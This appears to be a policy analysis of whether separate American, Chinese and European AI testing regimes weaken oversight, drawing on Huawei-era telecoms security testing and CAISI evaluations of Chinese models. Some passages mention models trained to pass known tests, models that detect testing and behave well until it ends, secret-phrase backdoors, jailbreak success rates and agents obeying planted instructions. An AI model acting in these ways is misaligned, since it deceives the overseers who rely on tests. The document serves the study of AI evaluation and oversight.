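A government may not believe a warning from a rival. When Western governments excluded Huawei, the Chinese government called their security concerns a pretext, and it could say the same about an American finding that a Chinese model is dangerous.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. The official believes that American testers would report danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 10% of the time if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, an American warning should then raise the official's estimate to 69%:

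(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

But if the official thinks the Americans would report danger for 80% of safe Chinese models, the same warning raises the estimate only to 22%. The official would then have little reason to act, even if the testers were honest and correct.

The argument depends on officials being unable to check the finding themselves. Following the International Network's advice on making tests repeatable would make checking easier. A sceptical government can download an open-weight model and rerun the test. It can't do that with a classified test of a closed model, so distrust would do the most damage in such cases.

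### Why the least-tested model can matter most

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer used an imaginary round island to illustrate what economists call a weakest-link problem. Each citizen owns a wedge of the island and builds a sea wall along its outer edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, however high the other walls are.

Misuse or malfunction of AI in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Huawei. A criminal who wants help with a virus needs only one capable model that will give it, so strict testing of all the others offers victims little protection. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release and which the contributors estimate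 are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

The comparison with the island is inexact because even a well-tested model carries some risk. Suppose nine of ten capable models have been tested and repaired, and each has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year. The tenth has not been tested or repaired, and has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 5.9%. Halving the risk from all nine tested models would lower this only to 5.4%, while halving the risk from the untested one would lower it to 3.4%.

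For other risks, average quality matters more. If chatbots sometimes give patients the wrong dose of a medicine, the total harm depends on how often each chatbot is wrong and how many people use it. If a poorly tested chatbot makes twice as many errors as its competitors but has 1% of the users, its extra errors raise the total by only about 1%. A regulator would do more good by improving the most popular services. Most of the victims would also live in countries where the chatbot is sold, and those countries' regulators could act without foreign help.

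The weakest-link argument therefore applies only to models that are capable of causing severe harm across borders and that either are available to someone who would misuse them or might cause the harm on their own. An untested model that lacks this capability is not the weakest link. Testing also makes a model safer only if it leads to action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

### What a split would take away

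A sceptic can object that there is hardly any global oversight to weaken. The International Network does not include China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that even national testers often have little authority. The British institute publishes its findings and Japanese officials report theirs to their ministry, but neither can make a developer change a model.

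A deeper split between the United States and China would therefore end little formal cooperation. A split among Western governments could end more, including joint tests such as the British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 and the Network's common advice on reporting results. The Network's members have also used the same testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, in a pilot exercise.

The loss from a split looks much larger when compared with what cooperation could achieve, such as a shared list of untested models, a division of work among testers and a reliable system of warnings. But a split can take away only cooperation that would otherwise have happened. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* offers some hope of such cooperation, describing testing for dangerous abilities before release as the strongest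 point of agreement between the two countries.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more cautious. It concludes that rivals could more easily work together on protocols and methods for verifying that each side keeps its promises than on evaluations and the infrastructure for running them. If so, common procedures are a more realistic baseline than joint testing of closed models by Washington and Beijing, which would be unlikely even without a deeper split. Bengio and colleagues also point out that coordination has drawbacks, including long negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to experiment, so only the net benefit of coordination should count as lost in a split.

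Separate regimes may also be an early stage of cooperation. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules mostly began at the local or national level and later contributed to international standards. AI testing could develop the same way, unless governments commit so much law, staff and software to incompatible tests that combining them later becomes too expensive.

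## The case that separate testing regimes do little harm or some good

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), the American and European policy researchers Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. They prefer many overlapping bodies, so that if one stalls or makes a mistake, others can carry on.

Supporters of separate regimes make different arguments. Some doubt that a global body would work well, while the Trump administration objects to global rules on principle. Others think the United States, the EU and China mean such different things by "safety" that they would have few results to share. The argument most directly about testing is that a second test, designed by different people, may catch what the first one missed.

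### One global body or many

Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization governs much of international trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. A central body usually has more power and saves its members from paying repeatedly for the same work. It can also keep rules from conflicting. For example, from 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

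But central bodies tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. If governments took that long to negotiate an AI test, developers would have replaced the models it was designed for many times. Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could take part, and Cihon and colleagues expect the leading AI powers to be similarly reluctant.

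If every country uses the same standard, they also share its flaws. Suppose every government used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to decide which models to test. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer operations might escape testing in every country. Today American officials might still notice that model, because they look at hacking ability instead. Cihon and colleagues note that a decentralised system fails this badly only if all its parts fail at once. They warn that locking in a poorly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

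A single global testing body would also give anyone who wanted to weaken the rules one place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that manipulation is harder when several bodies can each block a change. But with several bodies, rich companies and powerful states can afford to send people to every meeting, while small countries often can't.

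Separate regimes might also learn from each other. Academics call a system with several centres of authority "polycentric", and many of them draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Faveri and colleagues cite her studies of how governments, private groups and local people managed shared resources such as fisheries and water without a single authority. Kerry and colleagues expect overlapping AI bodies to produce "natural experiments", some of which will succeed while others fail.

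Governments, however, keep most of the results of these experiments in AI testing to themselves. If China's checks on training data made models safer, American officials would have trouble finding out. Allies share ideas more easily. Kerry and colleagues describe how the G7, a group of rich democracies, based a 2023 code of conduct on promises the White House had obtained from AI developers. The OECD, a larger group of mostly rich countries, then developed a system for companies to report how they were following the code.

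Few people in this debate want regimes that ignore each other. Kerry and colleagues concede that divergent rules can harm oversight and let companies seek the weakest ones, and they want national safety institutes to recognise each other's work. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a later discussion, organised by some of the same researchers, agreed that fragmentation causes problems without deliberate coordination. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights but otherwise experiment with different policies.

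Kerry and colleagues compare their ideal system to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a broken link. The comparison is a good one, but the internet can do this because its networks use common protocols, which separate testing regimes lack. A government cannot fall back on a foreign test in the same way if it can't read the report or doesn't trust the tester.

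### The American objection to global rules

The United States objects to global AI rules more strongly than these researchers do. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), head of the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, officials use safety as an excuse for central control, which makes tyranny more likely. He also feared the world would neglect AI as it had nuclear power. He said rules focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries.

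President Trump repeated the objection in November 2026 at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", but also that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China.

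Washington also worries that China could capture international bodies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government objected to Chinese influence in them and to codes of conduct that promote values at odds with American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*. The worry has some basis. China's own plan seeks a "widely recognized" framework for AI safety, as Just Security reports, and China's domestic tests cover political content. An American official could reasonably fear that a common safety standard would cover it too. But Washington has not given up on international bodies, since the Action Plan also recommends using America's position in them to promote its own approach.

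The case for local rules is strongest where AI's effects are local, as when a country decides how its schools or hospitals use AI. Local rules offer less protection against a model released abroad that helps criminals attack the country's power grid.

Kratsios' point about established companies is also an argument against separate regimes. If each regime's safety tests and paperwork cost a developer $2 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 10% of it to enter one market and 30% to enter three. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend less than 0.1% to enter all three. The start-up would therefore benefit most if regimes accepted foreign test results.

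The comparison with nuclear power also helps Kratsios's argument less than it seems to. Later in the speech, he named lack of trust as one of the two main limits on American use of AI. If he is right, credible safety tests could speed up adoption.

Most importantly, he and Trump object to global rules and central control, and governments can exchange test results without either. The United States already does this in the International Network and has tested a Chinese model jointly with Britain. It also signed the New Delhi summit's declaration (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). The American objection is therefore a reason to reject a global regulator, but not to ignore foreign testers' findings.

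### Different meanings of "safety"

A split would also do less harm if the United States, the EU and China were never testing for the same thing. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the three regulate different things under the same name. They analysed official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but do not say how many texts they used.

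Their software first joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. It then moved a window of 15 terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. It scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two terms appeared together as often as chance would predict. Guo and Zhang linked the high-scoring pairs into a network of terms for each jurisdiction. They looked for the closest neighbours of "safety" and the terms with the most influential connections, which they took as a sign of how each government enforces its rules.

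| | Closest neighbours of "safety" | Terms with the most influential connections |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, certification bodies |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment and finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They believe technical adjustments cannot align the three, so governments need ways to translate between regimes more than uniform rules. From such a translation, an American official might learn that a Chinese service had refused 96% of requests for forbidden content, and that this result is not evidence of whether the underlying model can hack.

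The study acknowledges that policy texts may differ from what officials do, that it covers only three powers, and that its texts come from a short period. The American evidence has further weaknesses. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the American texts, against 154 times in the European ones. Because the window moves one term at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows. The study lists exactly 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", which implies that each word appears once in the whole American collection. Trump has also rescinded Executive Order 14110, as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) confirms in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy.

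The European result is more reliable, since "health" appears 83 times. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so some of the difference found for China may come from comparing a broad word with a narrower English one.

Even if the study is right about policy in general, the three powers name the same worst dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two governments that disagree about political content could still both want to know whether a model can help make a virus. A split would therefore do little harm where the regimes have different aims, but more where they are worried about the same danger.

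### Why a second test might catch more

Developers can train a model to pass a test they know without fixing the fault it is meant to detect. If governments used several different tests, a developer would have to prepare for each, and might find it easier to fix the fault. This is plausible, but secrecy may matter more than the number of tests. A single tester that wrote new tasks for every model would be just as hard to prepare for. And a model that could recognise when it was being tested, and behave well until the test ended, might pass every test.

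A rival government may also look harder for faults than a model's home government would. The Action Plan tells CAISI to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Chinese regulators are unlikely to look for these faults, because their tests require politically acceptable answers. But rivalry also gives testers a reason to exaggerate what they find, and an intelligence agency that discovered how to hijack a foreign model might keep the method secret and use it.

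How much a second test helps depends on whether the two tests tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses a dangerous flaw with probability *q*. Let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the tests always miss together. The probability that both miss the flaw is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first part is the probability if the misses are independent, and the second accounts for the tests' tendency to fail together. The table uses *q* = 0.3. Its last column adds the two tests' chances of a miss and subtracts the chance that both miss, which would otherwise be counted twice.

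| Correlation (ρ) | Both tests miss the flaw | At least one test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the governments exchange results, they miss a flaw only when both tests miss it. When each test has a 0.3 chance of missing a flaw, independent tests cut the risk to 0.09, while two tests that miss the same flaws are no better than one. If the governments don't exchange results, each bloc still faces a risk of 0.3, however different the other's test is.

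If governments don't share their results, different tests can be worse than a single shared one. Suppose a flaw can cause harm across borders, but each government can make the developer repair only the version sold in its own territory. Everyone is then exposed if either government misses the flaw. If each test has a 0.3 probability of missing it, the probability that at least one government does so is 0.3 with a shared test and 0.51 with independent tests. The argument from diversity therefore supports using different tests, but not withholding their results.

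Developers could spread some of the benefits of testing across borders. If American testers told a company about a flaw and it fixed every version of its model, users in Europe would benefit even if American and European officials shared no results. This would not work if officials kept the finding secret, and the fix would not reach copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

Separate governments' tests are not independent if they use the same public benchmarks or rely on the same company's evidence, because their misses will be correlated. By talking to each other, the governments could do better than independence. If one knew where the other's blind spots were and concentrated on them, the correlation could become negative. At −0.2, the probability that both miss would fall to 0.048.

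A second test also has drawbacks. If each test wrongly flags about 10% of safe models, and these errors are independent, the two tests together will wrongly flag about 19%. Separate testing also divides skilled staff between two tests. If the two governments could pool their staff to build one test that missed only 15% of flaws, two separate tests that each missed 30% would together miss fewer only if the correlation between their misses was below about 0.29.

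The calculation also assumes that both tests cover the same flaw. China's compulsory tests do not cover hacking ability, so they would almost always miss a model's dangerous hacking skill. If an American test missed it with probability 0.3, the chance that both tests missed it would still be about 0.3, even if the two countries shared all their results.

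## Whether the telecoms experience carries over to AI

Chinese and Western engineers are still writing one 6G specification in 3GPP, even though Western governments have spent years pushing Huawei and ZTE out of their networks. But they cooperate for commercial reasons that mostly don't apply to AI testing. The security testing of telecoms equipment by governments and companies is much closer to what AI testers do, and it has a less encouraging record than the work on standards.

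### What holds a phone standard together

A phone is useful because it connects to equipment that other companies made. Each operator that adopts a standard makes it more valuable to everyone else who uses it, which economists call a network effect. If a manufacturer left the standard, its customers would complain immediately. Safety evaluations don't have to connect to anything. Testers in London and Beijing can use unrelated methods on the same model without affecting how it runs in either city. There is also no equivalent of roaming, because a chatbot doesn't need local test results to work for someone travelling abroad.

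There is a weak network effect among testers, because the more institutes use a method, the more results a new result can be compared with. But regulators and researchers get most of that benefit. A developer can sell its model without such comparisons, and might even prefer that nobody could compare the model with a safer rival.

Patents also give phone makers a reason to cooperate, since Qualcomm and Huawei each own methods that the other needs. Testing institutes have no similar leverage over each other, because they either keep their methods secret or give them away. Anyone can download Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so a Chinese laboratory could still use it after refusing to cooperate.

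A split in testing should also cost less than a split in phone standards, because it requires only a second test of the same product, whereas separate phone standards require a second product. China Mobile's separate 3G network cost roughly $30 billion by Caixin's estimate. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 million on thorough safety tests. If three regimes reject each other's results, the company pays for the tests three times, which adds about 1% to its total costs.

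A split in AI testing may also hurt different people than the telecoms split did. Operators and manufacturers bore the cost of the split between GSM and CDMA, and they ended it when one side's equipment became cheaper. If AI testing splits, much of the harm may fall on people hurt by a model that another government's test would have caught. They can't lobby for a common test in advance, because they don't know they will be harmed.

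AI testing could therefore split more easily than 6G and stay split for longer, but the split would also be easier to reverse. A government that changed its mind could start using foreign test results within weeks, whereas an operator that chose the wrong phone standard has to replace its base stations.

### Britain's Huawei laboratory

A base station can follow every 3GPP specification and still contain a flaw that lets an attacker in. Security testers who look for such flaws are in much the same position as AI testers, because both examine a complicated product that its maker keeps changing and understands better than they do.

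The most thorough attempt to test a distrusted supplier was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 a board supervised the centre. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and outside auditors checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

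The staff could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds its software. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that in 2019, 39 of them completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of whole network installations, and met a target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. They reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks had dealt with it, as they did in 2019.

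The staff also had to know that the code they read was the code running in British networks. They checked this by establishing "binary equivalence", which means showing that the inspected source code produces exactly the software that the company ships. By the time of the 2020 report, they had done so for eight product builds. Huawei made this harder by supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators. The company said that all five came from a worldwide product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not use security analysis done in other countries.

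The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report* it concluded that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its report for 2017–18 it offered only limited assurance of this. In March 2019 it offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and it repeated that verdict in its 2020 report. The centre was still finding basic faults, such as default passwords and weak encryption. In one product, the code that handled messages from users was so poor that the NCSC told Huawei to rewrite it completely. Huawei introduced another major flaw while fixing the immediate ones. The company had promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software engineering, but the board had seen nothing to make it confident that this would work.

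The HCSEC Oversight Board also reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. They resulted from bad engineering, and any attacker could exploit them. Huawei (2019) said the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", or deliberately hidden ways in. The NCSC's opinion doesn't establish this, because it covered only the defects that the centre had found, and a backdoor disguised as an ordinary mistake would be hard to tell from the many real mistakes.

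These findings did not directly cause the British ban of July 2020. The board had no input into the decision, which followed the NCSC's review of new American restrictions on Huawei's chips. American restrictions also threatened the centre's testing. Huawei had begun to replace American components after the first sanctions in 2019, and early signs were that the centre would need more staff time and hardware expertise to be as confident about the new designs. It might then have had to examine fewer products. Testing existing equipment could not show ministers what Huawei would have to build next, or whether Beijing would one day give the company an order.

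The centre was still useful. It found flaws that operators then fixed, and it helped Britain use Huawei's equipment for a decade with a fairly good idea of what was wrong with it. It stayed open after the ban because operators had years to remove what they had already installed. Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* quotes the 2021 report as finding "no overall improvement" during 2020, while Huawei pointed to passages that praised its progress.

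### Shared schemes: NESAS and Common Criteria

Few countries could afford a centre like the one in Banbury for every supplier, and the mobile industry wanted one inspection that every country would accept. In 2019 the GSMA, the operators' trade association, launched the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which it had developed with 3GPP. Auditors first examine how a manufacturer designs its products and handles security flaws. An accredited laboratory then tests a particular product against security requirements that 3GPP wrote. For example, a base station must discard control messages that fail an integrity check, because someone may have tampered with them.

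Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE all took part in NESAS, which gave them common standards for security tests, as 3GPP had for radio. Huawei's 5G equipment passed in 2020, the same year Britain and Sweden excluded it. Both could happen because NESAS assesses whether a product meets a list of requirements and whether its maker follows sensible procedures, but not whether a foreign government might force the maker to break those procedures.

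German law has treated technical security and the manufacturer's trustworthiness as separate questions since 2021. Critical 5G components need a technical certificate, and Germany's cybersecurity agency created a national certification scheme based on NESAS for that purpose. The interior ministry can still forbid a certified component if it considers the manufacturer untrustworthy, for instance because a foreign government controls it.

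Common Criteria is an older and much broader scheme for the security of computer products, from smart cards to firewalls. The maker states what its product is supposed to protect against, a licensed laboratory checks whether it does, and a national authority issues a certificate. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates. More than 30 countries now belong to the arrangement, among them India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and most of the larger EU states. Only some members issue certificates, and the rest accept them.

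China is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, although it has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard and certifies products against it. Chinese and Western laboratories can therefore work from the same specifications, but assurance is still split because the arrangement gives Chinese certificates no standing in the United States or Germany.

Even members recognise each other's certificates only within limits. Since 2014 they have had to recognise only fairly basic evaluations, unless they jointly wrote the requirements for that type of product. They can also refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national law. Recognition covers only the technical finding, so when Spain's authority certified the software of a Huawei 5G base station in 2020, no other member had to let Huawei into its networks.

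### The American ban on Chinese test laboratories

The United States has recently begun to distrust Chinese tests of any country's products, as well as Chinese products themselves. Phones, cameras, computers and other devices that emit radio waves need authorisation before they go on sale in the United States. For many of them, a laboratory recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must measure properties such as interference and the radio energy a user absorbs. Until 2015, the FCC accepted laboratories only in the United States and in countries with mutual recognition agreements (FCC, 2026). It then opened the system to other countries, and most of the work went to China, where most of the devices are made.

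The FCC's order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), adopted in May, barred laboratories owned, controlled or directed by a "prohibited entity". The term covers governments that the United States officially regards as adversaries, as well as companies on the Entity List or several other blacklists. A 10% stake counts as ownership, and the rule applies wherever the laboratory is located. By the time of a second order under the same title (2026), the FCC had stopped recognising 23 laboratories, including joint ventures that carried the names of the Western testing companies UL and TÜV Rheinland.

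On 29 October 2026 the FCC's commissioners voted to drop every laboratory in countries that deny equal treatment to American ones, starting in December 2028. The vote was unanimous, according to Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026). China is the most important of the countries affected. Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones only about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as in 2025.

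The first rule depended on a laboratory's ownership and the new one depends on its location, so a Western company's laboratory in Shenzhen will also lose its recognition. Neither rule depends on whether the laboratory measures accurately. American accreditation bodies had found China's recognised laboratories competent, but the FCC notes that accreditors do not consider national security. FCC chair Brendan Carr argued that laboratories see confidential designs months before a product's launch and could steal those designs or approve insecure equipment. The FCC also wants testers to be obliged to answer its questions, either by American law or by an agreement with their government.

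Some laboratories had done bad work. In June 2026 the FCC took action against one that had submitted copied and pasted test reports (*In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action*, 2026). But fraud at one laboratory justifies removing that laboratory, which the FCC can already do. Only reciprocity and security could justify banning all of a country's laboratories. Chinese experts quoted in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) objected that the ban would raise costs and disrupt supply chains, including American ones.

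The ban is a bad sign for AI testing. Measuring radio emissions is a mature discipline with agreed methods and units, and a doubtful regulator can buy the device and measure it again. If the United States won't accept Chinese results even for radio emissions, it is unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that an AI model is safe. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also runs AI safety benchmarks, is on the FCC's list of laboratories it no longer recognises.

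### Distrust of skill and distrust of motive

A customer may distrust a supplier for being careless or disloyal. Banbury's testers could find many careless mistakes, because these are common and nobody is trying to hide them, but a disloyal supplier would try to hide any backdoor from the testers.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a product contains an accidental flaw, and that testers would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 1%. Now suppose the official also thinks there is a 10% chance of a deliberate backdoor, which testers would find only 30% of the time. After the same clean result, that estimate falls only to about 7%. Later software updates would make the result even less reassuring.

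Unsurprisingly, then, neither the centre in Banbury nor the certificates saved Huawei's place in Western 5G. Technical testing can still be useful between countries that are wary of each other. The FCC relied on Chinese laboratories for about a decade while relations with Beijing got worse. Testing can support trade for a long time if governments think the remaining risk is tolerable, but it cannot by itself persuade them to tolerate more risk.

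How far the telecoms experience applies to AI depends on what a government wants to know. An American agency considering a Chinese model may worry that its makers trained it to write insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears. Huawei's equipment raised the same kind of problem, and a clean test would reassure the agency only slightly. But if the agency wants to know whether criminals could use the model to break into a power company, the makers' loyalty hardly matters. Testers can give the model the task and see whether it succeeds. A success shows that the model is capable of it, whoever built it, although a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out its full ability.

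### Where AI is harder to test, and where it is easier

AI models change much faster than base stations. Banbury's two-year cycle would be far too slow for a company like OpenAI, which went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of 2026. A Common Criteria evaluation can take most of a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Developers can also change a model's filters or standing instructions overnight without renaming it.

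It is also harder to specify what an AI model should do. Testers can check whether a base station discards a tampered message, or whether a phone stays below the limit on absorbed radio energy. They have no comparable way to measure whether a model "does not help to make a biological weapon". The same answer about growing bacteria may be useful to a student and dangerous if given to someone who already has everything else needed for a weapon. Participants in a worldwide scheme modelled on NESAS would first have to agree on requirements that nobody yet knows how to write precisely.

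The most important difference is that anyone can copy an open-weight model. A government that distrusts a maker of base stations can protect itself fairly well by not buying its equipment. Banning a Chinese open-weight model from American offices would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against an American hospital. In telecoms, exclusion could take the place of testing, but a government that bans an open-weight model still needs to know what the model can do.

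Copying also makes testing easier. The centre in Banbury existed because Huawei agreed to it, and Huawei could decide what to show, but nobody needs Moonshot AI's permission to test Kimi K3. The problem of binary equivalence almost disappears, because two laboratories can each compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's files and confirm within minutes that they have the same model. Banbury needed a special project for each product build. A government with its own copy and enough computers also doesn't have to fear that the supplier will cut it off.

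Testers with identical copies of a model may still not understand how it works. Banbury's engineers could read Huawei's source code and see that a routine was badly written, but an open-weight model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and researchers can only partly work out what those numbers do. Testers would mainly have to watch how the model behaves, and they could easily miss a response that appears only after a secret phrase.

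The fingerprint does not help with a closed model, which runs on the developer's own computers. Foreign testers would depend on the company's consent, as the testers at Banbury did, and would need a way to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers use.

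## Whether different regimes' tests of the same model agree

Two laboratories may give different scores to identical copies of an open-weight model. American, British and Chinese testers mostly agree on which companies' models are strongest and which resist misuse best, but their scores agree much less. On one public hacking test, the highest score a Chinese organisation gave any model was 40%, while CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5 73.5%.

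### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. They covered DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. CAISI compared these with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models.

| Published | Chinese models | Compared with | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
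| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested jointly with Britain) | Unnamed leading American models | Far behind in hacking, the only subject tested |

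The gaps vary with the subject. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a set of maths problems and GPT-5 scored 92%. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to build attacks that used them. This test, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored about 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

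The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and a criminal who can keep trying may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, badly protected companies.

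CAISI's findings on safeguards have changed more than its findings on ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) led DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

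GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known attacks hijacked the model and that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to work on ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

These safeguard results compare different kinds of product. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' outer filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers without such filters, as anyone who downloads them can. Testing without filters is a sensible way to measure what a criminal could obtain, but it does not show how Z.ai's own online service behaves. China's compulsory assessment examines services with their filters on, so an American and a Chinese official could reach opposite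 conclusions about GLM-5.2's safeguards.

### What 200 points mean

To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability and each task as a question with some level of difficulty. A statistical program then finds the levels that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

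probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. At these scores, on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

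Suppose another laboratory gives DeepSeek V4 Pro better tools and more time, and the model's success rate on such tasks rises from 50% to 76%. If the improvement holds across all tasks, the model's estimated ability rises by 200 points and matches CAISI's score for Opus 4.6, even though the model is unchanged. Opus 4.6 might also improve with better tools, so the comparison is fair only if both models get them.

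CAISI deals with this by giving every model the same agent program, which lets it use tools and work in steps, and the same limits on how much text it can process. This makes its rankings more reliable than comparisons between its scores and another laboratory's. But identical treatment may not suit every model equally. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 maths problems, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. On questions of equal difficulty, a fall from 97% to 90% amounts to about 220 points, because it more than triples the rate of wrong answers. The effect on a model's overall score would be much smaller, since maths was one of five equally weighted subjects in the May evaluation.

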